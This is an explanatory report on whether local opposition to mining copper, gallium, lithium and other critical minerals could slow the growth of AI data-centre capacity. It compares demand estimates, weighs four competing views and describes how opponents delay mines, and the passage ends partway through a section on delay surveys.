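# Can Local Opposition to Critical Mineral Mining Constrain the Growth of AI Compute?

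## What AI computing takes from mines

Artificial intelligence runs on equipment made mostly from mined materials. AI compute is the total processing capacity available for training and running AI models, which in practice means chips installed in data centres that have electricity. A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers with their power supply and cooling. Building one takes large amounts of copper and aluminium, some silicon and lithium, and traces of lesser-known metals. Governments class many of these as critical minerals, meaning that they list them as economically important and at risk of supply disruption. The United States added copper to its list in November 2025.

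Mines for these minerals often face local opposition, meaning resistance by people who live near a mine or hold rights there, through protests, votes, lawsuits or objections to permits. A company can hold every legal permit and still lack a social licence, which is the continuing acceptance of a mine by the people it affects. Governments also restrict supply, usually for their own reasons. Resource nationalism is a government's use of ownership rules, taxes, quotas or export limits to gain more control over its minerals or more revenue from them. An export control is a rule that bans the export of a good or requires a licence for it. Whether local opposition or government restrictions could slow the growth of AI compute depends first on how much of each mineral data centres need and what they need it for.

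### From deposit to data centre

A copper mine starts with geologists finding a deposit. A company then drills to measure it, applies for permits, raises money and builds the mine. The lead time, from discovery to first production, averages 17 years for copper mines, according to *Copper in the Age of AI*, a study by Yergin, Pascual and colleagues that the data and analysis firm S&P Global published in January 2026. Much of that time goes on permits, environmental reviews and consultation with communities. These stages give opponents most of their chances to intervene, although protests and court rulings can also close a working mine.

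A copper mine crushes its ore and separates out the copper minerals as a powder called concentrate. A smelter melts the concentrate into crude metal, and a refinery purifies it. In the broad sense, refining covers every step that turns ore or concentrate into metal or compounds pure enough for industry. China does the largest share of this refining for most of the minerals in a data centre. Factories make the refined copper into wire, bar and tube, which other factories use to build cables, transformers and cooling plates. Contractors then install the finished equipment. Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, while world demand was 28 million. Recycled metal makes up most of the difference.

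Companies very rarely open a mine for gallium or germanium. Producers recover both metals as by-products, so output depends mainly on how much of the main product they make. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) describes the processes. Plants treat bauxite, the ore of aluminium, with hot caustic soda, and gallium comes out as a side stream. Germanium is extracted from zinc ores and from coal fly ash, the fine residue of burnt coal, using hydrochloric acid and distillation. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy and mineral markets, finds in its 2026 minerals outlook that by-product supply responds less to demand and price. A higher gallium price does little to increase bauxite mining, and a protest against a bauxite mine affects gallium supply only indirectly.

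Rare earths, a family of 17 chemically similar metals, go through more processing steps. After mining, a separation plant isolates the individual elements, and other plants turn them into metal, then alloy, then magnets. Lithium from rock or salty groundwater is refined into a chemical that goes to a battery factory. Bottlenecks can form at any of these steps, and a blocked mine directly affects only the first.

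### In the chip

A processor is mainly silicon. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) names ultrapure silicon as the main semiconducting material in processors and in high-speed memory and storage. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and a GPU as sold also contains other materials. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on language models for Portuguese, estimates how much of each element in its Nvidia A100 GPUs could be attributed to training its models. Copper dominates the result, mostly because of the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat off the chip. Many of the other elements come to less than a milligram. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out material lost in mining and manufacture.

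According to the IEA, AI computing is done in silicon, while gallium nitride and gallium arsenide are used in the parts around the processor, such as radio-frequency components and power converters, which change the voltage of the supply. FP Analytics writes that AI training requires GPUs "containing gallium arsenide semiconductors", and the claim that AI chips depend on gallium is common, but the IEA's account fits better with how Nvidia's processors are built. The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that both gallium and germanium are used in optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back again. A gallium shortage would therefore affect power supplies and optical links first. Data centres need both, but designers have more ways to work around a scarce converter than a scarce processor.

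### In the building

Outside the chip, copper carries power through cables, busbars (solid metal bars for heavy currents) and switchgear (the switches and breakers that protect the circuits). It also carries data over short distances and removes heat through pipes, cold plates and heat exchangers. Aluminium does some of these jobs too, and is used for racks, casings and heatsinks. But it has only about 60% of copper's conductivity, so aluminium cables have to be thicker, and in a crowded server hall thicker cables take up space and block airflow.

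Data centres are packing more power into each rack, a cabinet of servers that takes up less than a square metre of floor. The IEA's follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts a rack of Nvidia's 2020 generation of chips at about 13 kilowatts and a rack of its Blackwell generation at 130 kilowatts, with the announced Rubin design reaching 600. At such densities, the usual 400-volt supply would need so much copper that the power equipment would take up as much room as the computers.

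One answer is to raise the voltage to 800 volts. The power a cable delivers is voltage times current, and the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the cable's resistance. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, which cuts the square of the current to a quarter. A cable with a quarter of the cross-section, and hence four times the resistance, then loses no more power than the old one did. Redesigning a product to use less of a material is called thrifting. In this case it increases the need for another mineral, since the new power systems depend on converters made with gallium nitride or silicon carbide.

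Operators are also replacing the copper cables between racks with optical fibre. Yergin and colleagues expect this to save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, but high-performance fibre contains germanium, which the IEA says has few substitutes.

Rare earths go mainly into magnets. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium make strong, compact magnets for cooling fan motors, hard drives and precision actuators. Optical parts use much smaller amounts of rare earths. These components don't perform the calculations, but a server hall without working fans or pumps soon has to shut down.

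Data centres use lithium in their batteries. They have long kept batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies, which provide power between a power cut and the start of the backup generators. AI has added a second use, smoothing swings in power demand. The GPUs in a training run compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange data, so the load of a large site can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Capacitors absorb the fastest swings and lithium-ion batteries the slower ones. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, and say sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium, could later complement lithium-ion ones.

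### In the power system behind it

Data centres need electricity, so a count of the metals used for AI computing has to include some of the grid. Transformers, which change voltage between the power line and the site, have windings of copper or aluminium around a core of special steel. Overhead lines mostly use aluminium because it is light and cheap. Underground lines use copper. Yergin and colleagues estimate that a typical underground transmission line uses 19.5 tonnes of copper per kilometre and a local distribution line uses 3.7 tonnes.

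Power stations also need copper, about 3.3 tonnes per megawatt for plants that burn fossil fuels and about 2.2 for solar farms. The solar figure understates the copper needed to supply a steady load, because panels produce their rated power for only part of the day, so each megawatt of load needs several megawatts of panels. Amanda Van Dyke, who founded the analysis platform Critical Minerals Hub, told Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* that roughly half of the physical materials in an AI data centre go into the supporting power infrastructure. That is one analyst's rule of thumb, but it is of the same order as the S&P Global figures for copper below.

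### The share of world supply

In April 2025 the IEA estimated how much of each mineral the data centres under construction in 2030 would need, and compared those amounts with total world demand in 2024. Its estimate for copper was 512,000 tonnes, or up to 2% of that demand. For gallium, the web edition of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives "up to 10%" of present supply, while the full report gives 11%. S&P Global's estimates cover only copper and are much higher than the IEA's.

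| Mineral | Year | Data-centre demand | Share of world total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2030 | 512,000 tonnes | up to 2% of 2024 demand | IEA |
| Silicon | 2030 | 75,000 tonnes | up to 2% of 2024 demand | IEA |
| Rare earths | 2030 | share only | over 3% of 2024 demand | IEA |
| Gallium | 2030 | share only | 10–11% of 2024 demand or supply | IEA |
| Copper, with power supply | 2025 | 1.1 million tonnes | about 4% of 28 million tonnes | Yergin and colleagues |
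| Copper, with power supply | 2040 | 2.5 million tonnes (range 1.7–2.7 million) | about 6% of 42 million tonnes | Yergin and colleagues |

These figures cover all data centres, including those that only host websites or company records. They are also uncertain. The IEA notes a lack of detailed data on what different data centres contain, and *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the composition of standard servers instead for the same reason. Other forecasts for copper vary just as widely. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* reports that Macquarie Bank expects data centres to use 330,000 to 420,000 tonnes by 2030, while the asset manager Sprott expects about 1.1 million tonnes a year.

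The IEA's 2025 shares probably still hold, because the forecast of data-centre growth behind them has hardly changed. Spencer and Singh's projection is close to the earlier one, with data centres' electricity use rising from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The new power designs might slightly lower the copper share and raise the gallium share.

The table omits lithium and germanium because the IEA's estimate does not cover them. The omission of lithium matters little for now, since the IEA expects electric vehicles, grid storage and other energy technologies to remain the main source of growth in demand. FP Analytics cites a projection that AI will raise demand for germanium by 37% and for gallium by 85% by 2033. Both figures appear to come from a market-research firm, and the gallium figure is hard to reconcile with the IEA's 11%.

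The two copper estimates differ for several reasons, including scope and the treatment of backup equipment. Of the 2.5 million tonnes that Yergin and colleagues at S&P Global forecast for 2040, 1.0 million is outside the data centre, half in power lines and half in renewable generation. Operators also commonly install one spare unit beyond the minimum, or a complete second set of everything, and the forecast includes the copper in those spares. Yergin and colleagues warn that this may make their figures higher than those of studies that leave the spares out.

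Spare equipment raises a data centre's copper intensity, the tonnes of copper used per megawatt of capacity. Yergin and colleagues estimate 30 to 40 tonnes for most data centres, 47 for an AI training site in China, and only 21 for the average cryptocurrency site, which can tolerate an interruption. They also expect a faster build-out, of up to 30 gigawatts a year through 2030. At 30 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, that would take 0.9 to 1.2 million tonnes of copper a year. The IEA's 512,000 tonnes would equip only 13 to 17 gigawatts at the same intensity.

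The S&P Global figures may be a high estimate. Their base case assumes that electricity supply will keep up with data centres' demand, and the 2040 forecast includes large demand from robots and self-driving vehicles that does not yet exist. The study's sponsors include the copper miners Anglo American, BHP, Freeport-McMoRan and Rio Tinto, although Google is also a sponsor and S&P Global describes the analysis as independent. However, the study's wider scope makes its count the better one for judging AI compute, because chips cannot add compute without power lines to supply them.

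On either estimate, data centres take a few percent of the world's copper, now and for the next fifteen years. Builders, carmakers and electricity grids take most of the rest. All of these users face the same forecast supply gap, which is the difference between projected demand and the output expected from existing and planned mines, before prices adjust. Gallium is the exception among the minerals in the table, because data centres could soon account for a tenth of its small market.

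### What "constrain" would mean

People who say minerals will constrain AI can mean different things, the mildest being that minerals will make it more expensive. Yergin and colleagues give the example of a 230-megawatt AI training site that contains 44 tonnes of copper per megawatt, or about 10,000 tonnes in all. At the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne, the copper costs nearly $115 million, about 4% of the $3 billion at which they value the project. Doubling the copper price would add another 4% to the project's cost. Even these percentages may be too high, because the S&P Global total of $3 billion may well leave out most of the chips. That total works out at $13 million per megawatt, and the IEA puts construction and installation alone, without servers, at over $10 million per megawatt in many rich countries. Including the chips would make copper's share smaller.

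Delay is more serious, because a single missing part can leave a site idle. If a transformer factory cannot get copper, or a maker of power converters cannot get gallium, a building full of finished servers sits unused, and the price of the missing metal does not indicate how much the delay will cost. The delay does end once the part arrives.

The strongest claim is that limited mineral supply will leave the world with less AI compute than it would otherwise have had, however much developers spend. This requires a mineral to be the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits growth and more of any other input would not help. If electricity or chips run out first, neither extra copper nor a blocked copper mine changes the amount of compute.

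A sensible threshold for a material effect is a one-year delay in the growth of AI compute, or 10% less capacity at a given date than there would otherwise have been. The two are similar for data centres as a whole. The IEA's forecast of their electricity use implies growth of about 14% a year, so a year's delay would leave capacity about 13% lower. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is forecast to triple between 2025 and 2030. At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 20% less capacity, and a 10% shortfall would equal a delay of about six months. Electricity is an imperfect proxy for compute because each generation of chips does more computing per kilowatt-hour, so a year's delay would reduce compute by an even larger percentage. A price rise meets the threshold only if it leads developers to build that much less.

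The quantities of copper at stake are small. A tenth of data centres' annual copper demand is about 50,000 tonnes on the IEA's estimate for 2030 and 110,000 tonnes on S&P Global's for 2025. Either amount is less than half a percent of world demand, and one large mine produces several times as much. Data centre developers can also bid for the copper that other buyers use, which is about 27 million tonnes a year.

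## Four views on whether blocked mines would slow AI

Few people dispute that when opponents stop a copper mine, the world ends up with less copper than it would have had, but opinions differ on how this would affect AI. Some expect data centres to face shortages along with everyone else. Others expect technology companies to pay enough to get the materials they need. A third group thinks refineries, factories and export rules matter more to AI than mines do, and a fourth argues that supply depends on whether the people near a mine agree to it. Few writers set out their whole argument in one place, and several write mainly about electricity or clean energy.

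### Blocked mines will slow AI

S&P Global's copper analysts and the mining industry supply the premises of this argument.

1. World demand for copper will grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040.
2. Without new mines or expansions, mine output will peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million by 2040. Recycling will grow from 4 million to 10 million tonnes a year, which still leaves the world 10 million short.
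3. A new copper mine takes 17 years on average, and opposition and lawsuits lengthen the wait.
4. Data centres have hardly any substitutes for copper, and the power system behind them has only some.
5. AI cannot expand without data centres and electricity.

Therefore, opponents who block copper mines will slow the growth of AI.

Yergin and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion, writing that copper "could be a constraining factor" on the supply of electricity and data-centre equipment, and therefore on the spread of AI. Opposition is only one of the obstacles they list, alongside falling ore grades, rising costs and governments that change their terms. They calculate that at the average copper price of 2025, about 40% of the new capacity that companies could build might not be profitable.

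Good data support the premise about lead times. S&P's 17-year average covers 214 mines discovered since 1983. Mines that opened in the late 2000s had taken 13 years to develop, and those that opened in the early 2020s had taken 18. About 12 of the 17 years go to exploration, studies and litigation, and only a little over two to construction. The average leaves out projects with no expected start date, so a mine that opponents have stalled indefinitely does not raise it. But the 12 years include drilling and engineering work that every mine needs, and S&P does not separate the time that opponents add.

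Long lead times also weaken the argument in one respect. A newly discovered deposit that opponents block today would not have supplied copper until about 2043. AI's growth over the next five years depends on mines that are already operating or close to construction, so opposition can affect it only by stopping one of those.

Mining companies gain if governments accept the argument, because a forecast of scarcity is a good reason to issue permits faster. Two of the copper study's sponsors, Resolution Copper and Northern Dynasty Minerals, have projects in Arizona and Alaska that have faced years of local resistance. Eleonor Kramarz, who heads S&P's consulting on critical minerals, calls for "a time clock on litigation" in the study's press release, *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens* (S&P Global, 2026), although S&P states that the study makes no policy recommendations. In the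 magazine of the American mining engineers' society, Smith writes that AI's demand for electricity raises "the strategic importance of domestic mining" (*Critical minerals, power infrastructure and the AI energy surge*, 2026).

The forecast could still be right, but it does not establish which users would go without copper. According to the press release, the ordinary economy and the energy transition would by themselves need over 7 million tonnes more than the world supplies in 2040. Most of the shortfall would therefore exist even if nobody built another data centre. In Axios' *Copper's emerging global needs include AI, defense and robots* (2026), Yergin calls copper "either the enabler or the obstacle to electrification", a claim about the whole economy. To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs the further premise that data centres would bear a real part of the shortage.

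### AI will outbid other users

Analysts of technology and commodity markets tend to reject that extra premise. Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. Data centres use a small share of the world's output of most minerals.
2. Minerals are a small part of the cost of a data centre, so a higher price hardly changes a developer's budget.
3. Opening late costs a developer far more than expensive metal does.
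4. When a metal is short, developers will therefore keep buying, while buyers who care more about price will use less.

Therefore, a blocked mine makes copper more expensive for everyone, but AI grows at almost the same pace.

The most direct statement comes from the consultancy Lux Research, whose *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* assumes that data-centre capacity doubles to 240 gigawatts by 2030. It uses a model 100-megawatt site to estimate the minerals in the extra 120 gigawatts. For nearly every mineral, the amount is 10% or less of annual world production. Lux concludes that data centres will probably outcompete renewable energy, electric vehicles and hydrogen for supplies. It expects delays to come from slow grid connections and local opposition to the data centres themselves.

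But Lux counted only the computing hardware and left out the electrical equipment, which contains most of the copper. Its study therefore provides evidence about silicon, germanium and rare earths, but little about copper, which is central to S&P's argument. Even the silicon figures are uncertain. At Lux's estimate of 30 tonnes per gigawatt, the whole expansion would need 3,600 tonnes, while the IEA expects data centres to need 75,000 tonnes in 2030 alone, so Lux and the IEA must be counting different things.

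For copper, the commodity data firm Kpler (2026) makes a similar case. Its analysts put data centres' use at about 500,000 tonnes, under 2% of the 28.7 million tonnes of refined copper that the world will consume this year. They call this demand unusually insensitive to price because copper is such a small part of a project's cost. They also infer that AI takes "a dominant share of the marginal tonne", because world consumption is growing by only about 450,000 tonnes a year. The inference is too strong because it compares data centres' total annual purchases with the increase in world consumption. Only the rise in data centres' purchases adds to that increase. In a tight market, though, even a modest rise can push up the price that other buyers have to pay.

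Estimates of the cost of delay support the argument better than estimates of tonnage do. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* calculates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. That is about ten times the value of the copper in such a site, using Yergin and colleagues' price and copper intensity for an AI training site. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) likewise describes AI companies as prioritising speed of deployment over other considerations because they fear falling behind competitors. Companies in that position will pay almost any plausible price for copper.

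Forecasters of AI compute have concentrated on electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *AI energy use* that AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. S&P counts 151 gigawatts for data centres of all kinds. AI's share of mineral use has therefore been smaller than the figures for all data centres suggest, though it is rising. Yergin and colleagues expect AI training sites to account for 58% of data centres' copper use by 2030.

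Lux and Kpler sell research to businesses and have no obvious stake in the answer. Carnegie's report is a plan for building AI capacity in what its title calls the free world. Companies raising money for data centres have good reason to want investors to believe that materials will not delay them.

Technology companies can outbid other buyers only if sellers are free to sell. Andy Home, a metals columnist for Reuters, doubts that copper will hold AI back but is more worried about gallium and germanium. In *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, he notes that Western supplies of both have been very tight since China restricted exports in 2023. Technology companies must compete with the Pentagon and a planned European stockpile for what is left, and he thinks it "by no means certain" that they will win.

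Outbidding their own electricity suppliers can also hurt AI companies. According to the website 3DTested, Charles Cooper of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told the Financial Times that the largest data-centre companies are "outbidding grid suppliers" for transformers and similar equipment. This supports the premise that AI companies win such contests. But if a utility cannot get transformers for its own substations, the data centre may have nothing to connect to. Latitude Media likewise argues that data centres will probably win in the short term, but that AI and the energy industry now depend on each other, so a shortage in one affects the other.

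### The limit lies after the mine

Several energy and minerals researchers think the argument over mines is about the wrong part of the supply chain.

1. Most of the material that AI needs goes into power lines, substations and the electrical systems of buildings, and little of it into chips.
2. What these need is processed material and finished equipment, such as transformer steel, purified rare earths and circuit breakers.
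3. A few countries, above all China, do most of the processing and can restrict exports, while makers of electrical equipment already have orders for years ahead.
4. More ore does not help if nobody has the capacity to turn it into these products, or if a government won't let them out.

Therefore, refining, equipment and export controls limit AI, and blocking or opening a mine makes little difference.

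The Payne Institute, a policy centre at the Colorado School of Mines, has published the most detailed version. In *Mineral demand from AI data centers*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled demand for 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. They assigned an amount of each material to each component, distinguished sites that train AI models from sites that run them, and let technologies such as battery chemistry change over time. Copper makes up 82 to 83% of the total mass, and 64% of that copper goes into the grid, according to Metal Radar's summary of the paper, *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*. Amoah, Brown and colleagues found that supply risk lies mostly in particular processed forms of the materials, and much less in the raw tonnage. Their essay for a wider audience, *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (2026), names power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity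 as the dominant constraints.

The grid share is uncertain. Yergin and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of data centres' copper in 2040 to power lines, and another fifth to renewable generation. The difference probably comes from how much of a new line's copper each team assigns to the data centre it serves. By either estimate, a large part of AI's copper is in equipment that technology companies do not usually buy themselves.

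*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in AI's supply chain, measures the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares in a market and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has everything. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100, which is the square of China's 90% share. Graphite processing scores 8,649, and large-scale cloud computing scores 1,410. Barclays analysts quoted in Axios' *AI development's other challenge besides power* call mineral dependence the "true linchpin" of AI's supply chain, and the threats they have in mind are trade wars, geopolitical conflicts and natural disasters.

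Other writers stress equipment. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* reports backlogs of several years for grid transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. Executives told the World Economic Forum that their three main risks were slow equipment deliveries, access to materials and dependence on a few suppliers. In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Van de Graaf (2025) counts minerals as part of the race but expects supplies of electricity and chips to determine its speed.

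AI can depend on minerals that a tally of a data centre's contents would miss. Many data centre developers cannot get enough power from the local grid and are buying gas turbines instead. Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, link these purchases to yttrium, a rare earth that manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings for turbine blades and that the United States gets from China.

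The argument suits people who want public money for refineries and factories. The Payne Institute belongs to a university that trains engineers for the mining and metals industries. The IEA advises governments, many of which worry about depending on Chinese refineries, but it belongs only partly to this camp. According to Latitude Media, the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* stresses China's hold on refining, but the agency also expects progress on the copper gap to have "a material impact on both data centres and the energy sector".

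Copper is the weak point of the argument. Smelters charge miners a fee to turn their concentrate into metal, and Yergin and colleagues report that these fees are at historic lows. Smelters accept low fees when they are competing for too little concentrate, so the world is currently shorter of mined copper than of capacity to smelt it. The reverse is closer to the truth for rare earths, because their processing is so concentrated. Even if the argument holds for the minor metals, it may not hold for copper, which AI uses more than any other metal.

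### Consent decides supply

Research institutes and charities that study mining conflicts begin from the people who live near the mine.

1. People who live near a mine or hold rights there can delay or stop it, whatever permits the company has.
2. They are more likely to do so when companies and governments leave them out, especially where earlier mines did damage.
3. Companies that reach fair agreements with them early face fewer protests and lawsuits.
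4. Skipping consultation to save time therefore loses more time than it saves.
5. Some communities will refuse a mine on any terms, and may be right to.

Therefore, the supply of minerals depends on the consent of communities.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, makes a practical case for engagement: "Skipping engagement doesn't reduce costs or compress timelines." It says that three mining projects, Pebble in Alaska, Twin Metals in Minnesota and Resolution Copper in Arizona, stalled because of strong local opposition, not slow officials. It also cites a survey that attributes most "permitting" delays to opposition or environmental concerns. Oxfam America's *Critical Mineral Security and the Social License to Operate* argues to the American government that a mine contributes to national security only while it produces, and advises officials not to invest in projects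 that are likely to meet resistance. *Critical minerals*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy institute, says that democracies have started to treat consent as an obstacle at the same time that China has learned it is not one.

The favourite example is the Stillwater platinum and palladium mine in Montana, whose owner and local groups have had a legally binding agreement since 2000. According to the World Resources Institute, the agreement sets stricter water standards than state or federal law, and the company pays for annual independent environmental audits. If pollution passes certain levels, a committee that includes community members must approve the company's plan to deal with it. The two sides have not gone to arbitration or court since the agreement began. Some advocates complain that it prevents harm without bringing the community many wider benefits.

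One peaceful mine does not prove that agreements prevent conflict, because companies may sign them mainly where the neighbours were already willing to bargain. Resources for the Future also cites forthcoming work by Jamie Pleune of the University of Utah, who finds that projects with longer environmental reviews are less likely to end up in court. This evidence is broader, but it has a similar weakness if agencies review some kinds of project more slowly than others. Companies can also overcome organised opposition without a binding contract. The World Resources Institute describes how the operators of Eagle Mine, a nickel mine in Michigan, gradually did so through environmental monitoring and local investment.

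The promise of faster mining is in tension with the right to refuse it. Oxfam holds that companies should operate only with the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples, meaning agreement given without pressure, before work begins and with full information. Asking communities properly should increase supply if most would accept a mine on fair terms, but it will reduce supply if many would refuse on any terms. Some clearly want to bargain. Several of the groups that sued over Hell's Kitchen, a lithium project in California, say they do not necessarily oppose it but want good jobs and a healthy environment. Disputes over culturally important land, like the one at the Thacker Pass lithium mine in Nevada, leave less room for compromise. Not every tribe near a mine will object, but these disputes could become common, since 89% of American copper reserves and 79% of lithium reserves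 lie within 35 miles of a Native American reservation.

The institutes and charities have their own commitments. Oxfam campaigns for the rights of affected communities, and the World Resources Institute wants minerals for clean energy. Arguing that fair treatment also produces more metal helps them with governments that care mainly about the metal. These groups say little about AI, and Resources for the Future mentions data centres only as another kind of project that neighbours resist. Their argument extends to AI only if lost metal output would affect data centres, which Lux and Kpler deny.

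Some scholars and activists go further and want to limit AI's demand for materials. In *Exploring Extractive Frontiers*, Mills Rodrigo interviews the political scientist Thea Riofrancos, whose book *Extraction* follows lithium mining in Chile, Nevada and Portugal. She argues that larger mines do more harm, so the way to reduce harm is to reduce demand. How much lithium a society "needs", she says, is "something we can collectively and socially determine". A country that builds public transport and compact housing needs less than one that replaces every large car with a large electric car. Her argument is about the energy transition, and she doesn't mention AI in the interview.

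Lipstein and Kneese (2026), in *US Critical Mineral Aggression Abroad Connected to Data Center Fights at Home*, do apply the idea to AI. Both are affiliated with Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. They say data centre batteries compete with batteries for the rest of the economy for the same minerals, and that the richest companies have no right to take them. They also see a tactical opportunity, because a developer who meets protests can build a data centre elsewhere, but a mining company has to go where the ore is. Campaigns that link opposition to mines and data centres could therefore "create chokepoints both upstream and downstream".

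Human rights groups provide part of the moral case. Amnesty International's *What are 'critical minerals' and why do they matter for human rights?* (2026) names AI as a growing source of demand and describes pollution, forced evictions and lost livelihoods around mines. The Oakland Institute, a think tank that campaigns on land rights, disputes that mining is mainly for the climate. Shales (2026), in *Most Critical Minerals Never Reach Clean Energy, Report Finds*, summarises its estimate that clean energy takes only about a fifth of critical mineral output, and that defence, aerospace, AI and construction absorb the rest. In IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), energy technologies remain the dominant driver of future demand, which is consistent with the Oakland Institute's estimate because that estimate covers present use rather than growth. But a limit on AI alone would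 spare few places from mining, because AI uses such a small share of most minerals.

Blocking mines could also leave carmakers, rather than data centres, short of lithium if data centres outbid them for the remaining supply. Thacker Pass, which Lipstein and Kneese use as an example, should produce enough lithium in its first phase for 800,000 electric cars.

### Where the views are compatible

Many of these claims can be true together. The world could fall 10 million tonnes short of forecast copper demand, as Yergin and colleagues fear, while data centres still got all the copper they needed and builders and carmakers absorbed the shortage. That outcome would confirm S&P's forecasts but refute its conclusion about AI. It would also confirm Lipstein and Kneese's complaint, since they object to what Lux predicts, that data centres will outcompete renewables and electric vehicles.

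S&P and Resources for the Future agree that conflict delays mines by years, and Yergin and colleagues accept that well-designed consultation can make a mine more legitimate and more stable. The sources disagree about the remedy. Kramarz wants deadlines for lawsuits and consultations, while Resources for the Future expects that spending more time with communities at the start would reduce lawsuits later. A government could do both if the deadlines left enough time to reach a real agreement.

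Mining companies and anti-mining activists have the most opposed aims of anyone in the debate, but both believe that stopping mines can hold back AI. Both also have reason to exaggerate the effect, because companies can use it to argue for permits and activists can use it to persuade people to join the protest.

The claims about refining and equipment are harder to reconcile with S&P's. Transformers contain copper, so a severe copper shortage could lengthen the wait for them. But if factory capacity is what limits transformer supply, a blocked mine matters only once the factories have expanded enough to need its copper.

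### The questions that divide them

Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and comes down to six questions.

1. How much output does local opposition take off the market? A list of stalled projects doesn't answer this, because some would have failed anyway for lack of money or good ore, and other mines may have produced more in response. S&P's argument needs losses that are large beside the whole world market, and that last.

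2. Who goes without when copper is short? If data centres cut their orders in step with everyone else, blocked mines slow AI. If other buyers give way first, AI pays more and carries on. Electricity companies are the difficult case, because data centres compete with them for equipment and also depend on them.

3. Which metals can a community actually block? Opponents can block copper and lithium mines directly, but have a weaker hold on by-products such as gallium and germanium.

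4. What do governments do? They can override opponents, side with them, or restrict mining and exports for reasons of their own. Since April 2025 the American government has put 13 domestic mineral projects on a fast track. If governments usually push contested mines through, opposition will cost less copper than S&P fears. If they do so and the conflict gets worse, Oxfam and Resources for the Future will have been right.

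5. How fast do alternatives arrive? Aluminium, optical fibre, recycled metal and stockpiles can all replace some of what a blocked mine would have produced. New mines elsewhere can too, but mostly too late for the data centres of 2030. What matters is whether the quicker remedies work within the year or two that a developer can afford to wait.

6. Which input runs short first? Copper may not be the binding constraint while electricity, transformers or chips are scarce. That could change as those shortages ease, so an answer for 2027 may not hold in 2035.

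## How often local opposition stops mines, and how much copper it has cost

Local opposition has closed one of the world's larger copper mines and held up several proposed ones for decades. The amount of copper lost is harder to establish.

### How opponents stop a mine

A large mine needs many approvals, and opponents can stop it by defeating one of them. They usually start with the environmental study. A government agency publishes a draft, the public comments on it, and the agency has to address the objections before it decides. A good objection can force the company to redo its groundwater model or move its waste dump.

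Some objectors also have legal powers. In Minnesota, the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Chippewa sets water standards for its reservation, which lies downstream of a proposed copper-nickel mine called NorthMet. In 2023 the US Army Corps of Engineers revoked the mine's wetlands permit because the project did not meet those standards. The mine's owner, NewRange, has since had to prepare a new application, according to The Northern Miner's *Bottlenecks slow US copper supply ambitions*. In October 2026 the state also told NewRange to complete another environmental study before seeking state permits, according to The Timberjay's *New environmental review required for NorthMet mine*.

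If the agency approves the mine, opponents can sue. They generally sue the agency, arguing that it skipped a step the law requires. A judge who agrees usually orders the agency to decide again, and the company has to wait for the new decision. Red Chris, a copper and gold mine in British Columbia, was supposed to open in 2007. Lawsuits over its federal review began in 2006, the courts eventually found the review inadequate, and the mine opened in 2015.

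Blockades work best against mines that are already running. Many mines depend on a single road or port, so a few hundred people can stop shipments, and the mine has to shut once its storage is full or its fuel runs out.

A local referendum seldom binds a national government, but it makes a mine much harder to approve politically. In 2021, voters in Cuenca, Ecuador, rejected large-scale mining near the city's water sources, an area that includes the Loma Larga gold project. The government licensed the project anyway in June 2025. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), S&P Global's latest study of lead times, reports that the government revoked the licence four months later, after protests by Indigenous groups, farmers and local authorities.

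Delay can also drive away investors. ERM, a consultancy that advises mining companies on sustainability, finds that small "junior" companies hold over 70% of the world's critical mineral projects. Most juniors have no income from a working mine, so they sell more shares to pay for each year of waiting. Larger companies can afford to wait but may decide that the mine isn't worth it. Anglo American, Rio Tinto and First Quantum withdrew from the Pebble project in Alaska between 2013 and 2018.

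Opponents who lose under one government can try again under the next. According to WorldAtlas' *What Happens To The Boundary Waters If The Mine Opens* (2026), the federal leases for Twin Metals, another copper-nickel project in Minnesota, have been cancelled and reinstated repeatedly across four administrations. A mine takes longer to develop than most governments last, so a company cannot rely on one government's approval.

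### What the surveys of delay measured

ERM's 2025 survey is the broadest attempt to count the causes of delay. ERM took 226 large projects from an S&P dataset that were not yet producing at some point since 2015, and searched company statements and news reports for delays and the stated reasons for them. About six in ten projects were delayed. Permitting contributed to 45% of the delays, stakeholder opposition to 26% and environmental concerns to 24%. Delays were most common in Europe, affecting 74% of projects, compared with 65% in North America and 56% in Asia Pacific.

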